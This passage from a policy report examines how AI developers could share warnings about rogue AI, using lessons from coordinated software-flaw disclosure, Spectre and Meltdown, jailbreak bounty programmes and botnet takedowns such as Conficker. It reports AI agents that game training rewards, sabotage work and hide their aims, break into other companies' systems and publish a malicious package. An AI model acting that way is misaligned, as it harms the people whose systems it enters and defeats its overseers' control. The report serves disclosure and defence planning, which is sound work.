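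Alaga and Schuett considered versions of their scheme that rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, or law, and one in which several developers hire the same auditor to test all their models. Irregular was in a similar position in 2026 because it ran tests for four competitors. An auditor required to notify all its clients could have passed on the news without waiting for any of them to volunteer it, but it would first have had to notice the problem.

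A model's capabilities trigger this scheme, so it could give rivals notice before an incident instead of after one. It would not cover a model with modest capabilities that reached the internet through carelessness. It also requires much more than sharing information, because competitors would agree to jointly stop work, which needs a stronger justification under antitrust law.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body. It could help by defining what counts as an incident, even if it didn't pass warnings between companies. Developers could then compare their incident totals, and a sharing agreement could refer to the definition.

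### Which arrangements cover rogue AI

The table separates arrangements that cover a developer's own misbehaving system from those that cover only outside attackers or software flaws. Competing developers are known to use only one of these arrangements, and it covers misbehaving systems least clearly. Two others cover them explicitly, but one is a draft that does not include the main developers and the other is a voluntary channel to the government.

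| Arrangement | A developer's own misbehaving system | Outside attackers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | In part, through "model autonomy" | Yes | In use since 2025 among six developers |
| Exchange on copied outputs | No | Yes, companies that copy models | Took place in April 2026 |
| SAFE | Yes, with certain near misses | Probably, if the attack works through an AI system | Draft of August 2026 |
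| Reports to NIST and the NSA | Yes, with near misses | No; cybersecurity reports go to CISA | Voluntary since October 2026 |
| AI-ISAC | Not mentioned in the plan | Yes | Planned |
| July 2026 alliance | No; it covers flaws that AI finds in software | Indirectly, by closing flaws they could use | Launched in July 2026 |
| Coordinated pausing | Only a dangerous capability, before any incident | No | Proposed in 2023 |

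## Coordinated disclosure of flaws

Software companies could once ignore reports of flaws in their products, just as AI developers can still ignore each other's warnings. The security industry responded with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public once it is fixed or a deadline has passed.

### From private report to publication

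Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially written payment order makes a program used by both banks reveal other customers' records. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Private report.** The researcher tells the program's vendor how to reproduce the flaw.
2. **Confirmation.** The vendor's staff reproduce it, judge how serious it is and work out which versions have it.
3. **Embargo.** Everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret for a set period.
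4. **Fix.** The vendor writes a patch, checks that the payment order no longer works and sends the patch to its customers.
5. **Publication.** The vendor and the researcher describe the flaw, usually under a number from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue, so that each bank can check whether it runs an affected version.

If several vendors have the same flaw, a coordinator can contact them all and negotiate a common disclosure date. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Following the procedure also helps researchers show they acted in good faith. Otherwise, a vendor could treat them as intruders.

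### Why a deadline changes the vendor's incentives

To patch a flaw, a vendor has to divert engineers and postpone features right away, while its customers bear most of the damage if attackers find the flaw first. Without a deadline, the vendor's easiest response may be to thank the researcher who reported the flaw and wait.

Since it began in 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days to patch the flaws it reports. If there is no patch by then, it normally publishes anyway. The vendor can no longer keep the flaw from its customers, but it can try to have a patch ready before they find out. A vendor that delays therefore knows when it will face the consequences.

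Google's Project Zero may find flaws in a competitor's products. In January 2015, it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft protested that this put customers at risk. The next month, Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch already scheduled. Since 2021, it has also generally withheld technical details for 30 days after a timely patch, so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets only seven days to patch it.

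Most vendors meet the deadline. By Project Zero's own count, vendors fixed about 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under the 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Vendors may have become faster for reasons other than the deadline, since the figures don't include flaws without one for comparison.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by the economist Ashish Arora and several co-authors, made that kind of comparison with older data. It used records of flaws from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to compare vendors' behaviour before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, the typical wait would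 fall from about 69 days to less than 30. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones.

This study measures the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline works mainly through the threat of publication. The published flaws were also not a random sample, although the analysis accounted for differences such as severity. The result is still good evidence that publicity changes vendors' priorities.

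Arora and other co-authors found that vendors patched a flaw faster when rivals in the same market had it too, probably because customers could compare the vendors. A 2006 study by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang used attacks on decoy computers to examine the harm from disclosure. When a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret, attacks on it spiked and then gradually declined. A patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so faster patching reduces harm only if customers install the patches, and those who don't may be worse off than before.

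### Spectre and Meltdown

The best-known embargo among direct competitors concerned Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and begins the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in the processor's fast memory, and a malicious program can use these to infer secrets such as passwords. Meltdown let a program read memory reserved for the operating system, mainly on Intel's chips. Spectre made other programs leak their own data, and it affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. Both were especially serious for cloud companies, which run many customers' programs on the same machine.

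#### Who was told

Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the processor flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Google's 90-day disclosure deadline would have ended on 30 August, but Google extended it because the fixes required changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services at once. The companies agreed to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018, 222 days after the report. Meanwhile, other researchers found the flaws independently, so attackers might have found them too.

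Intel and the other companies gradually brought in firms whose help they needed. The table shows what several groups knew and how prepared they were when the news came out.

| Group | When it learned | Position on 3 January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 | Had worked on fixes for seven months |
| Apple, Amazon and Microsoft | During the embargo | Apple had released a Meltdown fix in December; Amazon had protected nearly all its cloud machines; Microsoft released a Windows update that day |
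| FreeBSD, a free operating system | Late December | Had no patch ready |
| Many smaller cloud companies | From public reports | Had to work out which machines were at risk |
| CERT/CC and the US government's response team, US-CERT | From public reports | Had to advise the public without preparation |

Google found the flaws and could start protecting its own large cloud business in June, a head start that its smaller competitors did not have.

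#### How the secret came out

Developers of Linux, the operating system on most cloud machines, write their code in public. In late 2017, they rushed through a major change to how Linux separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs. The change slowed computers and the developers gave only a limited explanation, so observers suspected a serious hidden flaw.

On 26 December, an AMD engineer asked the developers to exempt AMD's processors from the change, explaining that the processors did not allow the kind of speculative access to protected memory that it guarded against. AMD had good reason to ask, because the change would have slowed its chips to solve a problem they didn't have. But attentive readers could tell from his explanation what to look for in Intel's chips. A blogger put the clues together on 1 January, and The Register, a technology news site, reported an Intel design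 flaw the next day. Google and the other researchers published their findings on 3 January, six days earlier than planned.

#### What the excluded lost

Smaller cloud companies lost time. DigitalOcean complained that Intel's embargo had limited its ability to understand the effect on its customers. According to TechCrunch, Scaleway, Packet, Linode and other competitors set up a shared chat channel to exchange test results and advice. Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system, called the arrangement "selective disclosure" because only the largest companies had received advance notice.

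Secrecy also hindered some of the people who had been told. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman later said that Intel had kept the companies that distribute Linux from talking to one another, so each worked on its own fix. CERT/CC advised people to replace their processors, which was impractical for almost everyone, and soon withdrew the advice. On 22 January, Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it made some machines restart unexpectedly. Wider testing might have caught the problem, but it would have meant telling more people.

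Intel told Congress that it had not informed US-CERT because there was no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. But The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. The Chinese government could therefore have learned of the flaws before the American government did, though the newspaper found no evidence of misuse.

The embargo did give users some protection. Competitors kept a valuable secret for seven months, and nobody has publicly documented an attack that used either flaw during that time. The main mistake was choosing whom to tell largely by their size and business ties. In 2019, Linux developers adopted a standing procedure for secret hardware flaws that lets them bring in the experts they need and requires participants to agree on whom else to tell.

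A similar embargo among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum could repeat the mistake. A jailbreak that worked on their models might also work on a smaller developer's models, or on open models that a hospital runs on its own computers.

### Jailbreaks that work on several models

Jailbreaks resemble software flaws. Someone who finds one can describe it to the developer and try it again after the developer changes its safeguards. The same jailbreak may also work on several competitors' products, as Spectre did. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to such flaws. They called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a centre to send each report to every developer concerned.

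*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a centre might sort the reports. Meta could subscribe to everything tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

At present, a researcher who finds a flaw usually has to notify each affected developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 questions, only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and the systems classified flaws in incompatible ways. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients did not pass reports on by default. A researcher with a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models might therefore have to report it five times.

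FLARE-AI presents a tool of the same name that creates one report, which a researcher can send to several developers, coordinators and databases. The design draws on interviews with 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Developers said that to find a fault they needed to know the model's version and mode as well as its name, and whether the user had reached it through a website, a direct connection or another company's product. Many existing forms do not ask for these details. The tool makes reports easier to send, but it does not ensure that developers act on them.

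In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreak reports from their security programmes. Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, and it relies on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both work for organisations that do AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation tests developers' models, so they have a stake in better access.

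OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Unlike an embargo, which has an end date, these agreements can keep a jailbreak secret even after the developer has fixed it. It is unclear whether the finder may tell a second developer whose model has the same weakness. In that respect the agreements are worse than the Spectre embargo, during which Intel's rivals knew about the flaw.

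Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 comes closer to coordinated disclosure. It doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no such agreement, lets them publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and explicitly allows them to tell other affected developers.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Developers that receive the same report need to agree on how urgent it is. Software companies often rate flaws with CVSS, a standard severity score. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar framework for jailbreaks that get AI models to help with cyberattacks. Business Standard reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and accept comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

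The framework scores four factors from 0 to 3 and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. The last column of the table applies each factor to a case the framework does not cover, an agent that breaks its limits without instruction.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Applied to a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do as well with existing tools | The model helps about as much as it would with no safeguards | No attacker gains anything |
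| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | Could measure how many kinds of task bring out the behaviour |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can start a largely automated attack | Nobody has to deploy it |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or equipment | Anyone can look it up | Could measure how often it happens in ordinary use |

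Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets no severity rating, whatever its other scores. That baseline rises as the tools improve. Anthropic illustrated this in its own earlier draft, which uses four similar factors. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

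A moving baseline directs effort to the jailbreaks that make attackers most dangerous. A jailbreak's severity rating can also fall because a rival released a more capable model with weaker safeguards, even if the first developer fixed nothing. Developers that compare ratings will therefore need to record the date of each assessment.

Anthropic's draft also allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that has no near-term fix. That rule would suit rogue behaviour, but the rest of the scale would not. If an agent broke into a company on its own, there would be no attacker whose capability gain could be scored. A scale for such behaviour would have to start with the harm an agent could do and how often it exceeds its limits.

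### When there is no patch

A model's tendency to misbehave is harder to disclose than a jailbreak because it may have no patch, no clearly affected version and no reliable test of whether a fix has worked.

Attacks on chatbots already pose a milder form of this difficulty. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reproduce text from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They pointed out that OpenAI could easily block this request, but that doing so would leave the underlying flaw in place, because it would not stop the model from memorising its training data.

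Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, explain why the standard procedure doesn't fit such cases. A software flaw often has a clear fix, but fixing a flaw in a model may require retraining it or changing what it is used for. Many companies update their models without showing users a version number, so researchers cannot confirm that an old problem is gone or that it ever existed. Models also make ordinary mistakes, so one email getting past a spam filter is weak evidence of a flaw. A simple method that gets any email past the filter is worth reporting.

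They propose that developers document each model's intended uses and limits. An independent panel would then decide whether disputed behaviour counts as a flaw. They also recognise that some events are unacceptable even once. An agent breaking into a real company is one example, so a developer need not wait for a statistical pattern before reporting it.

Testing a fix still requires statistics. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

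With rates this far apart, even a small test can separate two models. A partial fix for rare behaviour is much harder to confirm. Suppose a developer retrains a model that cheats in 4% of runs, hoping to halve the rate. The developer needs about 1,100 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the original model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, detecting a halving takes about 47,000 runs of each version. The result applies only to situations like those in the test.

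The reasons for an embargo also differ. Secrecy about a software flaw keeps it from attackers, but a model's tendency to misbehave without an attacker is dangerous whether or not outsiders know about it. OpenAI's July announcement gave criminals little they could use but prompted Anthropic's search. A developer might still withhold a prompt that reliably triggers the behaviour, since an attacker could use it. Otherwise, an embargo would mostly protect the developer's reputation. A deadline would still give the developer time to investigate without letting it delay the announcement indefinitely.

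### Disclosing the cause instead

One reply is that developers don't need a patch for the tendency if they can disclose what produced it. Much of an agent's training takes place in environments, which are sets of tasks with software that scores the results. If a flaw in the scoring lets an agent get a high score by cheating, the agent may learn to cheat. A developer that discovers such a flaw could disclose the environment's name and version, and others could check whether they had used it.

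Experiments support part of this reply. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a narrow training set can cause broad misbehaviour. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect also appeared in models from other developers, though often more weakly. It did not appear when the training requests included the explanation that the insecure code was for a security class.

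A rival that read this could look for similar data in its own training and try the remedy, even if its model behaved differently. Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect using environments from the company's real training. Models that learned to cheat there also became more likely to sabotage work and hide their aims. Several training changes reduced the problem. One was telling the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which kept it from treating cheating as part of a generally bad character.

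Disclosing the cause works best when several developers use the same environment. As with shared software, the supplier can fix the environment, others can look up its version, and customers can confirm that they have the new one. The open connection in Irregular's test environments was a fault in this kind of shared environment.

But correcting the environment does not correct a model already trained in it. The developer has to retrain the model or add safeguards, and then measure the behaviour as before. The reply also assumes that somebody knows the cause. Finding the cause can require training several versions of a model that differ in one respect, which is expensive for a frontier developer and impossible for an outsider. In Anthropic's January incident, investigators identified the test fault that trapped the agent, but the fault doesn't explain why the agent then broke into someone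 else's machine.

A training method is harder to disclose than a faulty environment because it may be a trade secret. A notice could describe the method in general terms, but recipients might then be unable to tell whether their own method was similar enough to matter. Disclosing the cause of a flaw therefore works for shared environments and data, and for training methods that developers already discuss publicly. It isn't possible when a developer doesn't know what causes a model's tendency, which is probably when it most needs to warn others.

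### Early warning of dangerous capabilities

The same procedure could cover abilities that are dangerous even in a model that behaves as intended. O'Brien and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* after interviewing 66 experts. "Dual-use" capabilities, such as finding unknown software flaws, can serve attack or defence. Their definition also includes evading human control through deception.

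The scheme has three roles. A finder, usually the developer or an outside evaluator, discovers the capability. A coordinator, preferably in the US government, receives the report and decides who needs it. Defenders, who may be agencies, other AI companies, cloud providers or, for a biological risk, companies that make DNA, then act on it. The coordinator would share the report with only a small group, to give defenders as much time as possible before the news became public.

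O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a hypothetical model that learns to break into critical infrastructure partway through training. The developer reports the capability and strengthens its own security. The coordinator alerts CISA, which verifies the result, and agencies then use the model to find and patch weaknesses. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. Nobody fixes the capability itself, but secrecy gives defenders time to protect the targets, as it did for the cloud companies that knew about Meltdown.

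The scheme can work only if hostile actors either do not know that the capability exists or cannot use a model that has it. If the model might escape control, the developer's security must also be good enough to contain it. OpenAI did not meet this condition in July 2026. The developer would be both the finder of such a risk and the main defender against it, so a report to the government would help mostly by alerting others that might have the same problem.

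The interviews also showed why developers might stay silent. They feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputation. They had no single office to report to, and no existing agency was clearly responsible for loss of control. Testing could itself create legal risk if, for example, a model worked out classified facts about nuclear weapons. To reduce these obstacles, the proposal includes legal protection, a standard form, and agreed thresholds for what to report and when to escalate.

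Only parts of the scheme have been put in place. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the existing federal reporting requirement. Two months later, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement gave its members a way to share information about capabilities of concern with each other. California then passed SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The October 2026 federal guidance gives companies government contacts for control incidents, which occur after an agent has acted.

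Events in June 2026 may have made companies more cautious about reporting. Satter's *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models over alleged national security concerns, and that the company disabled a version of Mythos. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the loss of access to Claude Fable 5, days after its launch, to an alleged jailbreak with narrow effects. Anthropic later restored the model. Whoever told officials about the jailbreak, other developers could see that such information might force them to withdraw a new product. A coordinator that wanted voluntary reports would need to say in advance what kind of evidence could lead to a suspension order.

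Defenders also have less time than before. Satter reports that CISA cut the deadline for US government officials to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days, citing threats from AI. That deadline is for installing patches and is separate from the 90 days Project Zero gives vendors to write them. But if AI lets attackers find the same flaws sooner, competitors may not be able to keep a flaw secret for nearly as long as the seven months they managed in 2017.

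## Joint takedowns of botnets

A patch can keep attackers out of a computer but does little once they control it, so competing security companies also work together to cut attackers off from infected machines. In a takedown, the companies remove the servers, domain names or accounts the attackers depend on. The equivalent for a rogue AI would be to take away its accounts, its passwords and the computers it runs on.

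### How defenders cut off a botnet

A botnet is a group of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. The computers regularly contact a command server for instructions. If the malware has made the bank clerk's computer part of a botnet, the thieves can use the computer to steal passwords one week and send spam the next.

The malware needs a way to find the command server. If it carries a fixed internet address, a hosting company can disconnect the machine at that address. Attackers therefore often use a domain name, which they can point to a new server whenever they lose the old one. But each ending, such as .com, has a registry, a company that keeps the master list of names and can block or reassign any of them.

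Suppose researchers take the clerk's malware apart and find the domain name it uses. They gain control of the name by persuading the registry or obtaining a court order, then point it at a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to receive a botnet's traffic. The clerk's computer now contacts the sinkhole and gets no instructions. The sinkhole records the computer's internet address, so the defenders can ask the bank's internet provider to warn the bank. The malware stays on the computer until somebody removes it, and if the thieves have another way to reach the malware, they can send it an update with a new domain name.

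### The Conficker Working Group

In November 2008, a worm called Conficker, malware that copies itself from one machine to another, began to spread among Windows computers. Four weeks earlier, Microsoft had patched the flaw that Conficker used, but one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Most estimates put the number of infected machines at more than five million, and one put the peak at 15 million.

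Every day, each machine infected with the Conficker worm used the date to calculate a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could calculate the same list, register any one of the names and wait for the machines to connect. To stop this, defenders had to block all 250 names every day.

Researchers soon worked out the calculation and could list the names in advance, but registering them cost money. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a small company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. Symantec and Kaspersky, which sold competing antivirus products, helped with the cost. Shortly before, in late 2008, the security company FireEye had similarly registered the names that a spam botnet called Srizbi was due to use, but it could afford to continue for only about two weeks, and then the botnet's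 owners regained control.

The Conficker Working Group solved this problem by recruiting the registries. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) dates the group's mailing list to 28 January 2009. A few days later, researchers, Microsoft and three large registries met in Atlanta with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. The registries volunteered to block Conficker's names, and ICANN agreed to waive its fees. China's registry also joined, more readily than the group had expected. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had secured every Conficker name for the next ten days.

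Many of the members were direct competitors, including Symantec, McAfee, Kaspersky, Trend Micro, F-Secure, Sophos and ESET, which all sold antivirus software. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report that the Department of Homeland Security commissioned, draws on interviews with 15 members. It found that many companies joined with considerable reservations because they feared their work for the group could weaken their position against competitors.

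The sinkhole data was one concern, because a list of infected machines is also a list of potential customers for cleanup services. The group therefore stored the data at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which members regarded as neutral, and companies could restrict how others used what they contributed. Publicity was harder to manage. When a news article in early February credited two companies with a plan to register the domain names, some members accused others of taking credit for everyone's work.

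As in the Cyber Threat Alliance, however, members risked little by sharing information, because the worm was attacking their customers and Microsoft had already published the flaw.

#### The author's reply

Conficker's author evidently followed the group's work. In early March 2009, infected machines began receiving a new version, which researchers called Conficker C. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under 110 endings, most of them national ones such as .fr.

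The group had less than three weeks to win over registries in more than 100 countries. Some refused to block names without a court order, Piscitello reports, and because the list changed every day, even one day's delay could give the author access to the botnet. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it, but the great majority cooperated. Nothing happened on 1 April, by which time they had blocked every name, according to the Rendon Group.

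In March, however, the group had mistakenly left two or three domain names unregistered (the Rendon Group gives both figures), and the worm's author used them to move more machines to Conficker C. In all, nearly a million machines switched. The daily lists also contained some legitimate websites' domain names, including a Southwest Airlines domain that millions of infected machines were due to contact on 13 March. The airline avoided the traffic by redirecting the domain to a sinkhole.

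### The cost of one missed name

Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran reconstructed Conficker C's code and found that it generated 50,000 domain names a day, of which each infected machine tried only 500 (*Conficker C Analysis*, 2009). If Conficker's author registered one of those names, a given machine had about a 1% chance of trying it that day. Roughly a million machines were running this version in April, so a single name that defenders missed would have let the author reach about 10,000 of them a day.

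The earlier versions tried all 250 names, so if defenders missed one, the author could use it to reach any machine that was switched on. Conficker C made each missed name about 100 times less useful to the author, but it gave defenders 200 times as many names to block. If the author registered *m* names, the share of machines that would try at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *m*/50,000)^500.

| Names the author registers in a day | Names out of his reach | Machines that try at least one |
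|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 63% |
| 500 | 99% | 99% |

Blocking 99% of the names would therefore have done almost nothing to stop an author willing to register the rest. Getting nearly every country to cooperate would have been just as ineffective. The code chose at random among 116 domain endings (some countries had more than one), so each ending received about 430 names a day. If one registry had refused to help and the author had registered all of that day's names under its ending, about 99% of machines would have tried at least one of them.

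Even a 1% reach could have been enough, because machines infected with Conficker C could also find each other and pass on updates directly, without using domain names. In April 2009 the author used this second channel to install a program that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus protection. The group had cut the author off from the older versions of the worm, but never fully from Conficker C.

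Defenders could not use the sinkholes to remove the worm either, because infected machines accepted only files digitally signed by the worm's author. Those who owned the right domain names could still count the machines.

Registries later used the same method against a botnet called Necurs. In March 2020, Microsoft calculated more than six million domain names that Necurs would generate over the next 25 months and reported them to registries around the world, according to Threatpost's *TrickBot Takedown Disrupts Major Crimeware Apparatus*. That is about 8,000 names a day, compared with Conficker C's 50,000. The method still depends on the malware using predictable names.

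### Control denied, infections left in place

Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the working group had kept the author from controlling the botnet. They were judging their own work, but the mistakes of March support their view. When the group failed to block some domain names, the author used them within days to update machines, so he was still trying, and the blocking had been stopping him. This is better evidence for premise 2, that pooling reduced harm, than the figures that sharing centres publish about their own activity.

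It is much less clear how much harm the group prevented, because nobody knows what the author planned. The Rendon Group concedes that he did not seem to try his hardest, and that the publicity may have scared him off. He may also have wanted only the money from fake antivirus software.

The group failed to clean up the infected machines. Members called this work an "absolute failure" and said it was "barely even touched". They had concentrated on the daily lists of names, and they had no authority over other people's computers.

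*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used sinkhole records from 2009 to 2014 to estimate how quickly 62 countries cleaned up the Conficker worm. Six years after the worm appeared, nearly a million machines were still infected, although its author had abandoned it long before. After infections peaked, they fell by 37% a year in the median country, halving about every 18 months. In many countries, people were replacing old versions of Windows faster than that, which suggests that the owners of infected machines were unusually hard to reach.

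Some countries had set up national centres to pass sinkhole data to internet providers and help customers remove malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. Only a handful of countries had such centres, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. But participants in the German and Dutch centres confirmed that they had sent providers the Conficker data, so a lack of information was not the obstacle in those two countries.

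The group's success may have contributed to this failure. Providers had to pay for each cleanup, and a botnet that nobody controlled probably seemed a low priority. Asghari and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, because a machine that still has Conficker is open to other malware. Up to 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a later and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole. The overlap is 6% when the two lists are compared day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses.

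### TrickBot, Emotet and Operation Endgame

The Conficker Working Group relied mostly on volunteers and the consent of registries. Later takedowns made more use of courts and the police.

| | TrickBot, October 2020 | Emotet, January 2021 | Operation Endgame, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | US civil court orders | Criminal investigations in eight countries | Criminal investigations in several countries, with arrest warrants for 20 people |
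| Partners | Microsoft, security companies, and hosting and internet providers | Police and prosecutors, with Europol coordinating | Police and prosecutors, with Europol coordinating and security companies helping |
| Effect | 120 of 128 known servers disabled by 18 October | Police took over the servers and later used them to remove the malware | About 300 servers and 650 domains disabled |
| Time to recovery | Some activity within about a week | About ten months | About six months for DanaBot, one of the targets |

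TrickBot controlled more than a million computers, which criminals used to rob bank accounts and spread ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays). Microsoft obtained its first order from a federal court in Virginia on 6 October 2020, arguing that the botnet abused its trademark (Bajak, 2020, *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet*). *Microsoft and partners cut off key Trickbot botnet infrastructure* (Help Net Security, 2020) reports that Microsoft also claimed copyright in software code that the criminals had misused. Many countries have similar copyright laws, so the company could use the same argument abroad. Because the case was civil, Microsoft did not have to wait for the police to identify and arrest anyone.

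Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company first identified 69 of the botnet's servers and disabled 62. The operators responded by trying to add 59 more, and by 18 October Microsoft and its partners had disabled all but one of those. Microsoft went back to court for new orders as servers appeared, and hosting providers shared information that led to others. Microsoft could find a new server, complete the legal process and get the server disconnected in less than three hours, and one provider acted within six minutes of hearing from the company.

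These figures come from Microsoft and count only the servers it knew about. The security company Intel 471 also found that the operation was having an effect, although a few servers in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan still worked, according to CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption*. TechTarget's *Microsoft: 94% of Trickbot's infrastructure disabled* notes that other researchers had already seen TrickBot activity return. Microsoft's stated aim was to keep the criminals busy rebuilding until the US election on 3 November, rather than to destroy the botnet, and it reported that they were doing so.

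The police who took over Emotet, a botnet whose operators rented other criminals access to infected computers, redirected those computers to servers under police control. German police then sent out a replacement file that deleted the malware on 25 April 2021, something the Conficker Working Group had been unable to do. Even so, Emotet returned in November, when its operators began to rebuild it by installing it on machines that another botnet, TrickBot, controlled. This was possible because an earlier takedown of TrickBot had been incomplete.

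Operation Endgame, a European-led campaign that began in 2024, targets several botnets at once, which makes that kind of help harder to find. TrickBot was among its targets in May 2025. DanaBot, another target, returned in a new version that November.

Three cases are too few to show which legal route works best, and the recovery times measure slightly different things. TrickBot's is the time until researchers saw any activity, while Emotet's is the time until its operators began again almost from nothing. But Emotet's operators lost their infected machines as well as their servers, which probably partly explains why they took so much longer. In all three cases, enough of the people behind the botnet remained free to rebuild it.

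### Stopping a rogue AI on its developer's machines

A rogue AI has no attacker sending it instructions, so defenders would have no command server to seize. They would have to take away what the AI needs to keep acting. The table shows who could do this.

| What defenders take away | Counterpart in a botnet takedown | If the system runs on its developer's machines | If copies run elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
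| Accounts | Closing the attacker's hosting and domain accounts | The developer closes the accounts it gave the agent; outside services close any that the agent opened | Each service closes the accounts on its own site |
| Credentials | Replacing stolen passwords | Whoever issued each password or key cancels it | Whoever issued each password or key cancels it |
| Hosting | Disconnecting command servers | The developer shuts the agent's program down | Hosting companies and the owners of the machines disconnect them |
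| Computing power | None | The developer stops running the model | Cloud companies and owners disconnect machines that can run the model |

If a rogue AI runs on its developer's machines, the developer can stop it without a working group or a court order. The difficulty is identifying the developer. In July 2026, Hugging Face had shut an intruder out of its systems a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Sharing intelligence would help most at this stage, because other firms could alert the right developer to shut its system down.

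Switching the agent off does not undo what it has done elsewhere. Passwords it copied to an outside service still work until somebody changes them. A malicious software package, like the one Claude Mythos 5 published, stays available until its registry removes it. Cleaning up after the agent resembles the cleanup after Conficker, except that far fewer machines are involved and the developer has the logs to trace them.

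An agent can also run on a customer's computer while the model behind it runs on the developer's. The developer can then stop the agent by suspending the customer's account. But many agent programs can switch between models from different companies. If this one switched to a rival's model, the suspension would no longer stop it, and the first developer would have to warn the rival so that it could suspend the customer's account on its own service. The warning would need only an account name and a short description of the behaviour, so it would reveal little about the first developer's defenses.

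### Copies running elsewhere

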